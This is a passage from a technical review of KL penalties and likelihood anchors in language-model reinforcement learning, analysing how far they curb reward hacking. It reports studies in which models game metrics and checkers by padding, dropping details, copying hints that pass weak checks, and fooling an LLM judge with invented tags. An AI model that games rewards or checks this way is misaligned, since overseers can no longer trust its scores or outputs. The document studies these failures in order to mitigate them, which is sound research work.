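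KL ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

If p₀ is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the limit is 10 nats, which is the bottom row of the table.

Combining this limit with Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler one. The gain is at most √(KL/2), and KL is at most the gain divided by β, so the gain is at most 1/(2β). The same cap applies to any change in the share of gamed outputs. To guarantee that gaming rises by no more than 10 percentage points, this bound requires β = 5, a hundred times the value that Shah and colleagues used in their mathematics experiments. That setting also limits the gain in reward to 0.1. At the weights developers use, the bound guarantees almost nothing. A KL penalty may still work well at those weights, but only because the gamed outputs are rare, hard to learn or rewarded only slightly more than other outputs.

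Similarly, if a mixed objective never falls, the likelihood loss can rise by at most the gain in reward divided by the loss's weight, w. With the weight Paulus and colleagues used, the ROUGE-L gain from reward-only training would allow a rise of about 22 nats per summary, enough to make the reference summary several billion times less probable.

### No information about which outputs are wrong

Even a tight limit on how far a policy can move from the reference model does not determine whether it moves toward correct answers or toward gaming the metric. Moya and colleagues prove this with a thought experiment about a checking program that accepts two groups of answers, A and B. In one possible world, the answers in A are correct and those in B are *hacks*, wrong answers that the program accepts. In the other, the answers in B are correct and those in A are hacks. The rewards, reference model,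 and KL penalty are the same in both worlds, so training produces the same sequence of policies. If training makes B rarer without reducing A, it reduces gaming in the first world but makes correct answers rarer in the second.

Therefore, no method that uses only the reward, the policy and the reference model can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers. Moya and colleagues stress that this rules out only a guarantee for every case. A penalty may still work on a particular task, and extra knowledge can exclude one of the two worlds.

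For text, developers usually have some of that knowledge. They know, for example, that good summaries don't end in fragments. Developers who use a KL penalty against gaming assume that text is usually better when the reference model assigns it a higher probability. That assumption was safe for the gibberish in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment, but it doesn't help distinguish a good summary from a gamed one if the reference model assigns both the same probability.

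The likelihood loss adds outside information, since a person wrote the reference text, but only about that one text. If neither A nor B contains it, the only change that is safe in both worlds is to make both A and B less probable and the reference text more probable. That is ordinary likelihood training, and it loses the credit for good paraphrases that the reward was supposed to add.

Moya and colleagues reach the same conclusion about two other penalties. The first penalises the size of the reward's gradient, which keeps the average reward from being too sensitive to small changes in the parameters. If the checking program accepts every answer, the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect, however many are wrong. The second keeps the odds between two accepted answers close to their odds under the reference model. If the policy has learned to favour the correct answer more strongly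 than the reference model does, this penalty can pull it back towards the wrong one.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a deliberately weak check. The model had to replace six digits according to given rules and write out the resulting 12 digits, but only the last two were checked. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they showed the model examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of accepted answers on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct ones fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

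These runs, which had no KL penalty, show how little divergence may be needed for an already common exploit to make up nearly all answers. Hacks rose from 39.1 to 97.2 per cent of answers, which by the formula above requires a divergence of at least 0.8 nats. The real divergence was probably larger, since training changes other things too. At β = 0.05, a penalty on 0.8 nats would subtract 0.04 from the reward, compared with the 0.30 by which the reward rose. The runs don't show how well a penalty would have worked.

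Moya and colleagues then supplied the missing information by checking accepted answers for full correctness, and added a correction that made the wrong ones less probable. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they checked a random quarter. A program can decide correctness exactly in this task, but checking a summary would take human judgement, which text metrics were supposed to reduce the need for.

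### A stronger penalty as an earlier stop

If a penalty only limits distance, a penalised run should look much like an unpenalised run that ended sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this in experiments at OpenAI, though their rewards were learned models, not text metrics. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judgement and called its scores gold scores. They then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on its preferences and used PPO to train a policy against one of these proxies.

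The proxy's score kept rising during training. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, which is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold score well:

gold score = d (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

The score is zero for the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The score is back to zero at d = e^(a/b), where all of the improvement has gone. Since KL is the square of d, the second point lies e², or about 7.4, times as far from the starting model as the peak. (The formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.)

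Gao and colleagues then trained with several strengths of KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty affected how far each run moved along a single curve of gold score against divergence, without raising the curve, which is why they compared it to early stopping.

At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the flawed proxy reward than policies trained without it, but their quality was no better. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

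They were cautious about this result because they had seen some evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of the divergence, and it seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. The result also does not show what a likelihood loss on good human texts would do.

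Stopping early can be valuable, because a penalty that holds the policy near the peak gives the best result on this curve, while an unpenalised run left alone will go past it. But the peak is hard to find. Gao and colleagues could see it because they had the gold score, whereas the proxy's score keeps rising past it. A developer also cannot take the right divergence from someone else's experiment, because a and b change with the reward. None of the penalty settings changed the curve, but improving the proxy with a larger model or more training data did, and it led to higher gold scores.

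The right divergence also depends on the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. The improvement and the later decline both came at much smaller divergences than with PPO. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score, while a very small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour within a small KL budget. Two policies that have both diverged by 10 nats may therefore have gamed the reward to very different degrees.

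### Rewards with extreme errors

The gold score in those experiments declined gradually as the divergence grew. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a policy can also gain an enormous reward, with no gain in quality, while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on how often the error is extremely large.

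A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose that under the reference model the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Now let a policy write outputs with a reward above t a fraction 10/t of the time and otherwise behave like the reference model. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The table compares the resulting divergence with that for a light-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability e^−t:

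| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the reward high while the divergence shrinks towards zero, by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. The divergence stays near 10 nats with the light tail, because the more extreme outputs are so improbable under the reference model.

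Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence can't be noticeably better than the reference model, so all of its extra reward comes from error. The KL penalty can't prevent this because there is hardly any divergence to penalise.

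If instead error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. A weaker penalty then improves quality, even though the reward is imperfect.

Both results have limits. The first shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which could allow quality to grow too. The second depends on the error being independent of quality, which they say does not seem to hold in practice. When they tested two open reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring one 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than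 0.03.

The heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, because they can't exceed 1. With this bound, Pinsker's inequality implies that the gain in reward goes to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as a way to prevent the catastrophic case. An uncapped rule that awards a point for every keyword would be less safe, since only the length of the output limits the score.

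But a bounded metric is still easy to game, because gaming doesn't require extreme scores. The fragmented summary of the racing article outscored the readable one without coming near a perfect score. The encouraging theorem doesn't cover bounded metrics either, because their error can't be independent of quality. If quality is measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as the metric, the error of a text with a perfect score is 1 minus its quality, so the worst of these texts have the largest errors. Gaming a bounded metric depends on which high-scoring texts the policy can reach within the available divergence, and that can't be inferred from the tails of the error.

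### When staying close preserves the gaming

A KL penalty also preserves whatever gaming the reference model already does. This is clearest with a pass-or-fail reward, where a hack gets the same reward as a correct answer. Under the penalised optimum, outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) conclude from this in *Wrong the Same Way* that, on each prompt, the share of accepted answers that are hacks is the same as under the reference model at every value of β.

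Suppose the reference model gives 40 per cent correct answers, 10 per cent hacks and 50 per cent answers that the program rejects. At β = 1, the optimum has 58 per cent correct answers and 15 per cent hacks. As β approaches 0, these rise to 80 and 20 per cent. Weakening the penalty makes hacks more common, but no choice of β changes the ratio of four correct answers to one hack. In the two-output case, by contrast, the gamed output scored higher, so it dominated when β was low.

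Actual training can depart from this optimum in either direction. To study when it does, Li and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits on 64 prompts. The model had only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. For each prompt, the program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, the hack. In the starting model, hacks made up an average of 12.8 per cent of the probability assigned to accepted answers.

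When each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty cut the hack share to about 2.5 per cent. Each of these answers is rejected on the other 63 prompts, so training makes it less probable there. Since every prompt uses the same parameters, the answer also becomes less probable on the one prompt where it is accepted. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the hack share no longer depended on how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer.

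Adding a KL penalty undid this benefit. With β = 0.3, the hack share stayed at the starting model's level, and accuracy averaged 0.821 over ten runs instead of 0.978. Part of this loss occurs because the penalty slows learning in general. A hack share of 12.8 per cent would have limited accuracy to about 0.87 even if the program had accepted every answer, so roughly two thirds of the loss comes from the preserved hacks and the rest from answers that still failed the check.

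Different settings gave the opposite result. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer and the learning rate was three times as high, the hack share rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs. At even higher learning rates, wrong answers that only one prompt accepted also became more common. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty.

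By that test, a penalty would probably have helped in Moya and colleagues' digit task. About 44 per cent of the starting model's accepted answers were correct, and GRPO without a penalty reduced that share to about 2 per cent. A policy kept at the starting model's mix of correct answers and hacks would have had far more correct answers, although more than half of its accepted answers would still have been hacks.

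Li and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is tiny, with two-digit answers and hacks they planted during supervised training. Large language models may behave differently. A graded metric such as ROUGE also produces fewer exact ties than a pass-or-fail check. However, the algebra still applies to any two texts with the same score. If the reference model already pads or copies, a KL penalty therefore cannot reduce that gaming unless the metric gives padded or copied texts lower scores.

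### When an anchor does prevent gaming

Anchors can still work. According to Moya and colleagues, a KL penalty guarantees that hacks stay rare if they are rare under the reference model and the limit on the divergence is small. The guarantee requires both conditions. A small divergence doesn't help if the reference model already games the metric on a third of inputs, and the table above shows that a divergence of 10 nats can make even a one-in-a-million exploit the usual output.

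The more a model has to learn, the more divergence it needs. A model that already passes a check half the time can move to passing every time with a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At that divergence, an exploit that starts in one in a million outputs can't exceed about 7 per cent of them. A model that passes only 1 per cent of the time needs at least 4.6 nats to pass every time, and the same exploit could then reach 38 per cent. The KL penalty therefore offers much more protection when the model is already good at the task than when reward training has to teach it something new.

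In other experiments, Moya and colleagues simulated simple policies, without text or a KL penalty, that initially got two thirds of their answers accepted. The outcome depended heavily on what share of those accepted answers were hacks at the start. At 10 per cent, reward and correctness both rose throughout. At 30 per cent, correctness rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. At 50 per cent, correctness fell from the beginning.

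In the middle case, the outcome depends on when training stops. Stopping while correctness is still rising keeps a real improvement that further training would erase. A likelihood loss or KL penalty slows the policy's changes and so lengthens this period, which makes a developer who checks true quality every few hundred steps more likely to notice when it starts to fall.

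## Gaming that stays fluent

Anchors have been most clearly effective against gaming that produces garbled text. A likelihood loss rid Paulus and colleagues' summaries of stray fragments, and a KL penalty kept Ziegler and colleagues' model from writing gibberish. But a model can also raise its score by padding its answers, copying from the input, leaving out anything that might be wrong or repeating a stock phrase. The resulting text can still be fluent, and an anchor does much less to discourage it.

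### What a fluent exploit costs

A text is fluent if it reads as though a competent writer wrote it. Its quality also depends on whether it is true, covers what matters in the input and is the right length. The probability a language model assigns to a text mostly reflects fluency. The reference model's probabilities also depend on the input, so they carry some information about truth, coverage and length, but a missing fact or an unnecessary sentence may hardly lower them.

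Suppose a policy always ends its summaries with the same ten stray keywords, and the reference model gives each a probability of one in a thousand. The ending adds 10 × ln 1,000 ≈ 69 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.05, this lowers the reward by about 3.5, which is more than any gain in ROUGE could offset.

Suppose the policy adds an ordinary sentence instead. At the end of a complete summary, the reference model stops with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1. If the policy always continues, the log-ratio for that choice is ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.12. If it then writes the extra sentence just as the reference model would, the log-ratios of the remaining words are zero, so the penalty is the same for a long sentence as for a short one.

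Vague wording can incur an even smaller KL penalty. If the reference model writes "returned to Earth" in one summary out of five and something more specific in the others, a policy that always writes the vague phrase adds 1.6 nats of KL divergence, which reduces its reward by 0.08.

The likelihood loss discourages padding because a policy that pads gives less probability to the end marker where the reference text stops. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises by 2.2 nats. At Paulus and colleagues' weight of 0.0016, this is equivalent to a drop of 0.004 in ROUGE-L, so an extra sentence needs to match only a word or two of the reference to offset it.

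### Safer summaries with fewer details

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) trained summarisers to stop making claims that the source article doesn't support. The reward was a learned classifier's estimate of whether the article *entails* the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the article is. The paper used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the input. The opening sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article, so models trained on likelihood learn to add unsupported details.

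An article entails its own sentences and also very vague statements about its subject. Roit and colleagues therefore warned that a policy could game the entailment reward with summaries that mostly copy the article or are less informative. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty for diverging from the likelihood-trained summariser that training started from.

They weighted the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, so β is α/(1 − α). Their two main settings, α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, correspond to β = 0.11 and β = 0.25. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability, so raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the reward by 2.2. That offsets the penalty on about 20 nats of divergence at α = 0.1 and about 9 at α = 0.2.

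The table below gives results for their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The last four columns show how often raters answered yes to a question about each quality, with three raters for each of 100 articles. "Supported" means the article backs up everything in the summary.

| Summaries | Entailed (classifier) | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens | Comprehensible | Supported | Salient | Concise |
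|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 99.0% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 98.0% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 98.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| Reference texts | – | – | – | 99.3% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

Nearly all the summaries were comprehensible, but the share that the article supported ranged from 24 to 57 per cent. A safeguard that checked only fluency would not have distinguished the four rows.

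With the weaker penalty, the trade-off was that summaries became 18 per cent shorter than before reward training and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points. Copying was a smaller problem than feared. The share of summary tokens that also occur in the article rose from 69 to 75 per cent, but copied stretches stayed very short.

The model with the weaker penalty also had the best human ratings for support, salience and conciseness. Between likelihood training and α = 0.1, the classifier's score rose by 31 percentage points and the human score for support by 29, so the gain in reward was mostly real. The fall in ROUGE is poor evidence against this model, because raters found full support for fewer than a quarter of the reference texts that ROUGE compares it with. (The two runs also sampled at different temperatures, so α may not explain the whole difference between them.)

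Some of the improvement came from omitting details or making them less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases, all from the model with the stronger penalty, in which the classification of a summary changed between two checkpoints. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. For example, one summary initially included that police had made two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter, but later included only the arrests. In 13 cases, the policy had replaced a specific detail with a broader description, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

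Dropping a detail improves a summary if the article doesn't support that detail, and makes it worse otherwise. The reward is the same in both cases, and the KL penalty for leaving out a short phrase is small. The human raters may also overlook some of the lost information, since they can find a summary salient without noticing that a secondary fact is missing.

In a comparison of model sizes, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, omitted much more. Its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference texts, while those of the two larger models changed only slightly. Roit and colleagues call this hacking the reward. One of their two suggested explanations is that the reference model was as small as the policy, and a larger one may give lower probabilities to uninformative or copied summaries. If so, the same β protects less against gaming when the reference model is weak.

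### An almost perfect reward

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a learned reward is accurate on its test data but wrong about some rare pattern. All the runs included a KL penalty towards a likelihood-trained model.

In the most controlled experiment, a model had to complete Sudoku grids, so a program could check every answer exactly. The reward came from a classifier trained on 500,000 positive and 500,000 negative examples. Pang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only examples that ended in a 7. The classifier was correct on 99.3 per cent of its test examples, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 they tried.

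A generator trained only on likelihood completed 74.7 per cent of grids correctly, despite the mislabelled examples. During reward training, the average reward rose above 0.8 out of 1 and about 85 per cent of outputs ended in 7, but the share of correct outputs never reached 15 per cent. The classifier's accuracy did not prevent this because it was measured on the test examples, and training moved the policy towards a kind of output that was very rare among them.

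A stronger KL penalty might have prevented this failure. If the starting model ended grids in 7 as often as its training data did (0.1 per cent of the time), a model that ends 85 per cent of them in 7 has a KL divergence from it of at least 5.4 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would have been at least 0.54, a large part of the maximum reward. But Pang and colleagues chose the β that gave the highest validation reward, because they wanted to demonstrate gaming.

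In their translation experiments, a classifier trained on expert annotations scored each token by whether it was likely to be part of an error. Experts had marked 98.3 per cent of ellipses as free of errors, so ellipses earned a high reward. At β = 0.1, more than three quarters of translations eventually contained an ellipsis, and BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the likelihood-trained model. In another run, the model overused the word "conduct", producing phrases such as "conduct the military information". These phrases are grammatical but don't match the meaning of the source.

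According to Gehrmann, rewards that compare meaning instead of wording greatly reduced reward hacking, because relevant words without fluent context no longer raised the reward. Pang and colleagues tested one such reward, BLEURT, a learned metric trained on human ratings of translations. Training raised the BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of very long inputs became more repetitive. Very few of the human-rated translations were long or repetitive, and for long inputs BLEURT scored highly repetitive translations about the same as others (42.7 against 42.3). Repetition remained a problem even at large β.

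Pang and colleagues discuss mixed objectives and KL penalties as ways of keeping the policy near the likelihood-trained solution. They consider this a common way to reduce gaming, but they describe three limits. The likelihood-trained model may itself give high probability to bad texts, including repetitive ones and translations that are too short. If there are few reference texts, staying close to that model may also stop the policy from finding better outputs. Developers also need some measure other than the reward to tune the weight of the likelihood loss or KL penalty. Pang and colleagues support their argument with examples and did not run a comparison that isolates the effect of a likelihood loss.

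### Longer answers

Padding is probably the best-known kind of fluent gaming in chatbots. *ODIN* (2024), from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, measured how well ordinary training settings limit it. They started from Vicuna-7B, a chatbot, and trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. People preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs. The reward model agreed with them in 86.8 per cent of those pairs, but in only 39.3 per cent of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, which is worse than chance.

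They then trained policies with PPO at β = 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and varied several other settings. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's. Since GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, they compared policies at similar lengths.

A larger β limited the growth in length, but it also lowered the score against Vicuna because the policy stayed closer to Vicuna. As the calculation above would suggest, the KL penalty applies to all divergence, not just added length, so a β large enough to stop padding also suppresses useful changes that require a similar divergence.

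β had only a marginal effect once the researchers clipped the reward, treating any reward above a limit as equal to the limit. Clipping removes part of the incentive to pad, since extra length adds nothing once the reward reaches the limit, so the KL penalty has less to counteract. But the researchers had to tune the limit carefully, and the policy didn't learn when the limit was too low.

Subtracting a small amount of reward for every token also gave better scores at a given length. The method that worked best gave the reward model two outputs, trained one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and used only the second as the reward. On pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, the reward model's accuracy rose from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent, still below chance. In a small study with eight students, the raters preferred the resulting answers to those from a policy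 trained with a length penalty or the ordinary reward.

Padding can look harmless. In one example, the policy trained with the new reward was asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9 and replied in 18 tokens that the statement is wrong and the sum is 8. A policy trained with the ordinary reward and a length penalty used 69 tokens to give the same correction, repeat it as a basic fact and offer further help.

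The direction of the drift depends on the reward. Roit and colleagues' entailment reward made summaries shorter. In their comparison on a set of Reddit posts, an earlier model trained on human preferences produced summaries averaging 37 tokens, against 28 for their own likelihood-trained model. Summaries of any of these lengths can be fluent, so an anchor should do little to favour one length over another, beyond pulling towards the lengths typical of the reference model.

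### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

These three studies used learned rewards. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, trained modern language models with BLEU as the only reward and got good results on open-ended instructions, although BLEU measures word overlap, which is cruder than a learned reward, and the older results suggest that it should do worse.

They first checked whether BLEU matches human preferences. For each of 889 instructions from a public chatbot comparison site, they scored two answers by their overlap with reference answers from other language models. With five references, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one users preferred 74.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 76.7 per cent for a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1 per cent for choosing the longer answer.

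For training, they used GRPO with eight sampled answers per prompt. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they chose the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU, and trained for one pass through them. About 45 per cent of the reference texts in the pool came from people and the rest from language models. They compared the result with GRPO on the learned reward, GRPO on random rewards and likelihood training on the same references. The table gives average scores on four sets of test prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

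| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Likelihood, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Likelihood, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models almost as much as using the learned reward. Random rewards did not help, so the gain came from what BLEU measures and not just from running GRPO. But likelihood training on the same references for the same number of steps did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama.

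Two people also compared 120 answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained on the learned reward in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the other rater did so in 52.5 per cent. Both raters were co-authors, but they hadn't seen any outputs before and didn't know which model wrote which answer. Because they compared only these two models with each other, the results don't show how much either one improved on the starting model, or whether both had the same faults.

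Chang and colleagues looked for signs of gaming and found few. The BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 686 tokens per answer, compared with 947 after one pass of likelihood training and 554 with the learned reward. It was also less repetitive than the likelihood-trained model. When its claims were automatically checked against web search results, it scored best on two of three sets of questions. The check measures whether claims are supported, but not whether they answer the question.

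The clearest oddity was that the BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27 per cent (7B) and 52 per cent (3B) of their answers with "Certainly!". Chang and colleagues don't think this was reward hacking, because the phrase occurs in under 1 per cent of the references and so earns almost no BLEU. They suspect that GRPO amplified a slight habit from pretraining. The phrase may also have spread because it appeared in answers that were rewarded for following the instruction. The researchers removed such openings before the comparison, so the raters never saw them.

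Training on BLEU also did not prevent fluent errors on individual questions. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named a woman who had died and gave the wrong birthday for her. The likelihood-trained model and the learned-reward model made the same mistakes, and the learned-reward model added a numbered explanation of how to subtract one year from another.

### Why the BLEU results look better than the old ones

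Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, high-quality references and better training algorithms. They did not test these against the older setup, but some of their other experiments help separate the effects of these three factors.

The starting model probably matters most. A modern language model rarely writes the fragments or strings of keywords that score well, so reward training has little chance to reinforce them. Each of the main runs drew only 8 × 5,000 = 40,000 answers, so an exploit that occurs once in a million answers would probably never have appeared. The 2017 summarisers were much weaker, and presumably wrote cut-off sentences often enough for ROUGE to reinforce them.

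The Qwen models also started with a lot of room to improve. Asked for four headlines about bio-energy, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered with Python code and some Korean. BLEU easily separates such an answer from a relevant one, so at this stage a higher score usually means a better answer. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training on those with the lowest starting BLEU raised the average score from 34.3 to 45.3, while training on those with the highest lowered it slightly, to 33.4. When the answers are already close to the references, differences in BLEU may mostly reflect wording. Google's translation system was already roughly that close when reward training began, and its human scores stayed flat.

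The quality of the references seems to matter less than their length. In the same smaller experiment, references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a score of 42.4, and references from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 41.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked highest of the reference models on the chatbot site, gave by far the worst result, 34.6, which was almost no gain. Its answers averaged 670 tokens, but training cut the policy's answers off at 512, so the policy couldn't match the length of many references, and the brevity penalty would have reduced even its best scores.

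The choice of metric may also explain part of the difference. The worst older failures came from ROUGE, and BLEU is harder to game by writing more. Chang and colleagues also tried a reward that combined BLEU and ROUGE-L, using five references per prompt. The model trained on it scored 41.6, compared with 44.2 for BLEU alone with the same number of references, so adding ROUGE-L did not cause a collapse in a short run from a strong starting model.

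Chang and colleagues don't report a KL weight, so it is hard to give an anchor any of the credit. They trained with the open-source library TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from around that time includes a KL penalty in GRPO's objective, but a later version sets its weight to zero by default. Clipping, which TRL uses to limit each update, may not have restrained the policy either. With the default of one gradient step per batch, the policy being trained is the one that generated the samples, so the probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The low learning rate and the single pass through the data would still have limited how far the policy could move.

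## Removing, loosening or replacing the penalty

Many teams that train reasoning models on rule-based rewards now leave out the KL penalty. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, adds GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, also omits the penalty, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, follows DAPO in this.

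### Why recipes drop it

According to Lambert's book, as training runs grew longer and rewards became less prone to overoptimisation, teams removed the penalty so that the model could explore further. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that DAPO removed it on the view that a reasoning model may acceptably move far from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues write that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, citing Gao and colleagues' finding that it works like early stopping.

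Part of the slowdown comes from how GRPO compares answers. If all the answers to a prompt pass, or all fail, their rewards are equal and the reward gradient is zero. A KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model on that prompt. With eight answers per prompt, all eight pass in 43 per cent of groups when the pass rate is 90 per cent, and in 92 per cent of groups when it is 99 per cent. As the policy improves, the penalty therefore becomes the only training signal for more of the prompts. DAPO removes the penalty and also discards these uniform groups, so every remaining prompt provides a reward gradient.

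Ackermann and colleagues ran an experiment that tests whether the need for a penalty depends on the checker. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), once with a program that checked the answer and once with a small language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Both setups also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives true accuracy on test problems:

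| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. Ackermann and colleagues saw unpenalised models produce excess brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge, while its scores kept rising.

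Exactly how much the penalty hurt performance is uncertain, because Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 in the maths runs without tuning it and ran the larger model only once per setting. They also put the penalty in the loss, which did worse than the alternative in Shah and colleagues' comparison. But the gap of more than 50 points between the penalised and unpenalised judge runs is hard to attribute to tuning.

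Some rule-based rewards are hard to game, such as a program that compares a final number with the right answer. Others are easy to game, including ROUGE and the partial digit check in Moya and colleagues' experiment. The argument for dropping the penalty applies only to rules that are hard to game, but even recipes with reliable answer checks often include weaker rules. Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1 both among the models with extra rewards for format and among those without a penalty.

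DAPO also relaxes PPO-style clipping by allowing larger increases than decreases in a token's probability. Protection against gaming therefore depends mostly on the reward itself. DAPO makes one change to the reward, adding a soft penalty that grows once an answer passes a maximum length. This discourages very long answers but has no effect on padding below the limit.

### Why other recipes keep it

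Teams that keep the penalty in rule-based training mostly do so for stability. Ackermann and colleagues say Kimi K2 kept it for this reason. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives the same reason for the penalty in REINFORCE++, which subtracts it from the reward at each token and then normalises the result. An earlier Kimi model used half the squared log-ratio as its penalty.

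DeepSeek-V3.2 also kept a KL term, and ReToolSQL used one early in training. Lambert writes that a KL penalty was still the most popular restraint in 2026 when training on learned human preferences, where overoptimisation is the main worry.

A team can want a penalty to prevent sudden failures early in training and still find that it limits the model's improvement later. Saving computation seems a weaker reason to drop it. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths runs on eight GPUs, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds, so one more pass through a reference model should add little time, though the reference model still takes up memory.

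### Resetting the reference model

A *reference reset* replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy. This returns the KL divergence to zero and lets the policy move further from the original reference. Liu and colleagues proposed resets in 2025 for long runs on reasoning tasks, where the penalty had grown to dominate the reward. They reset the reference when the reward stopped improving.

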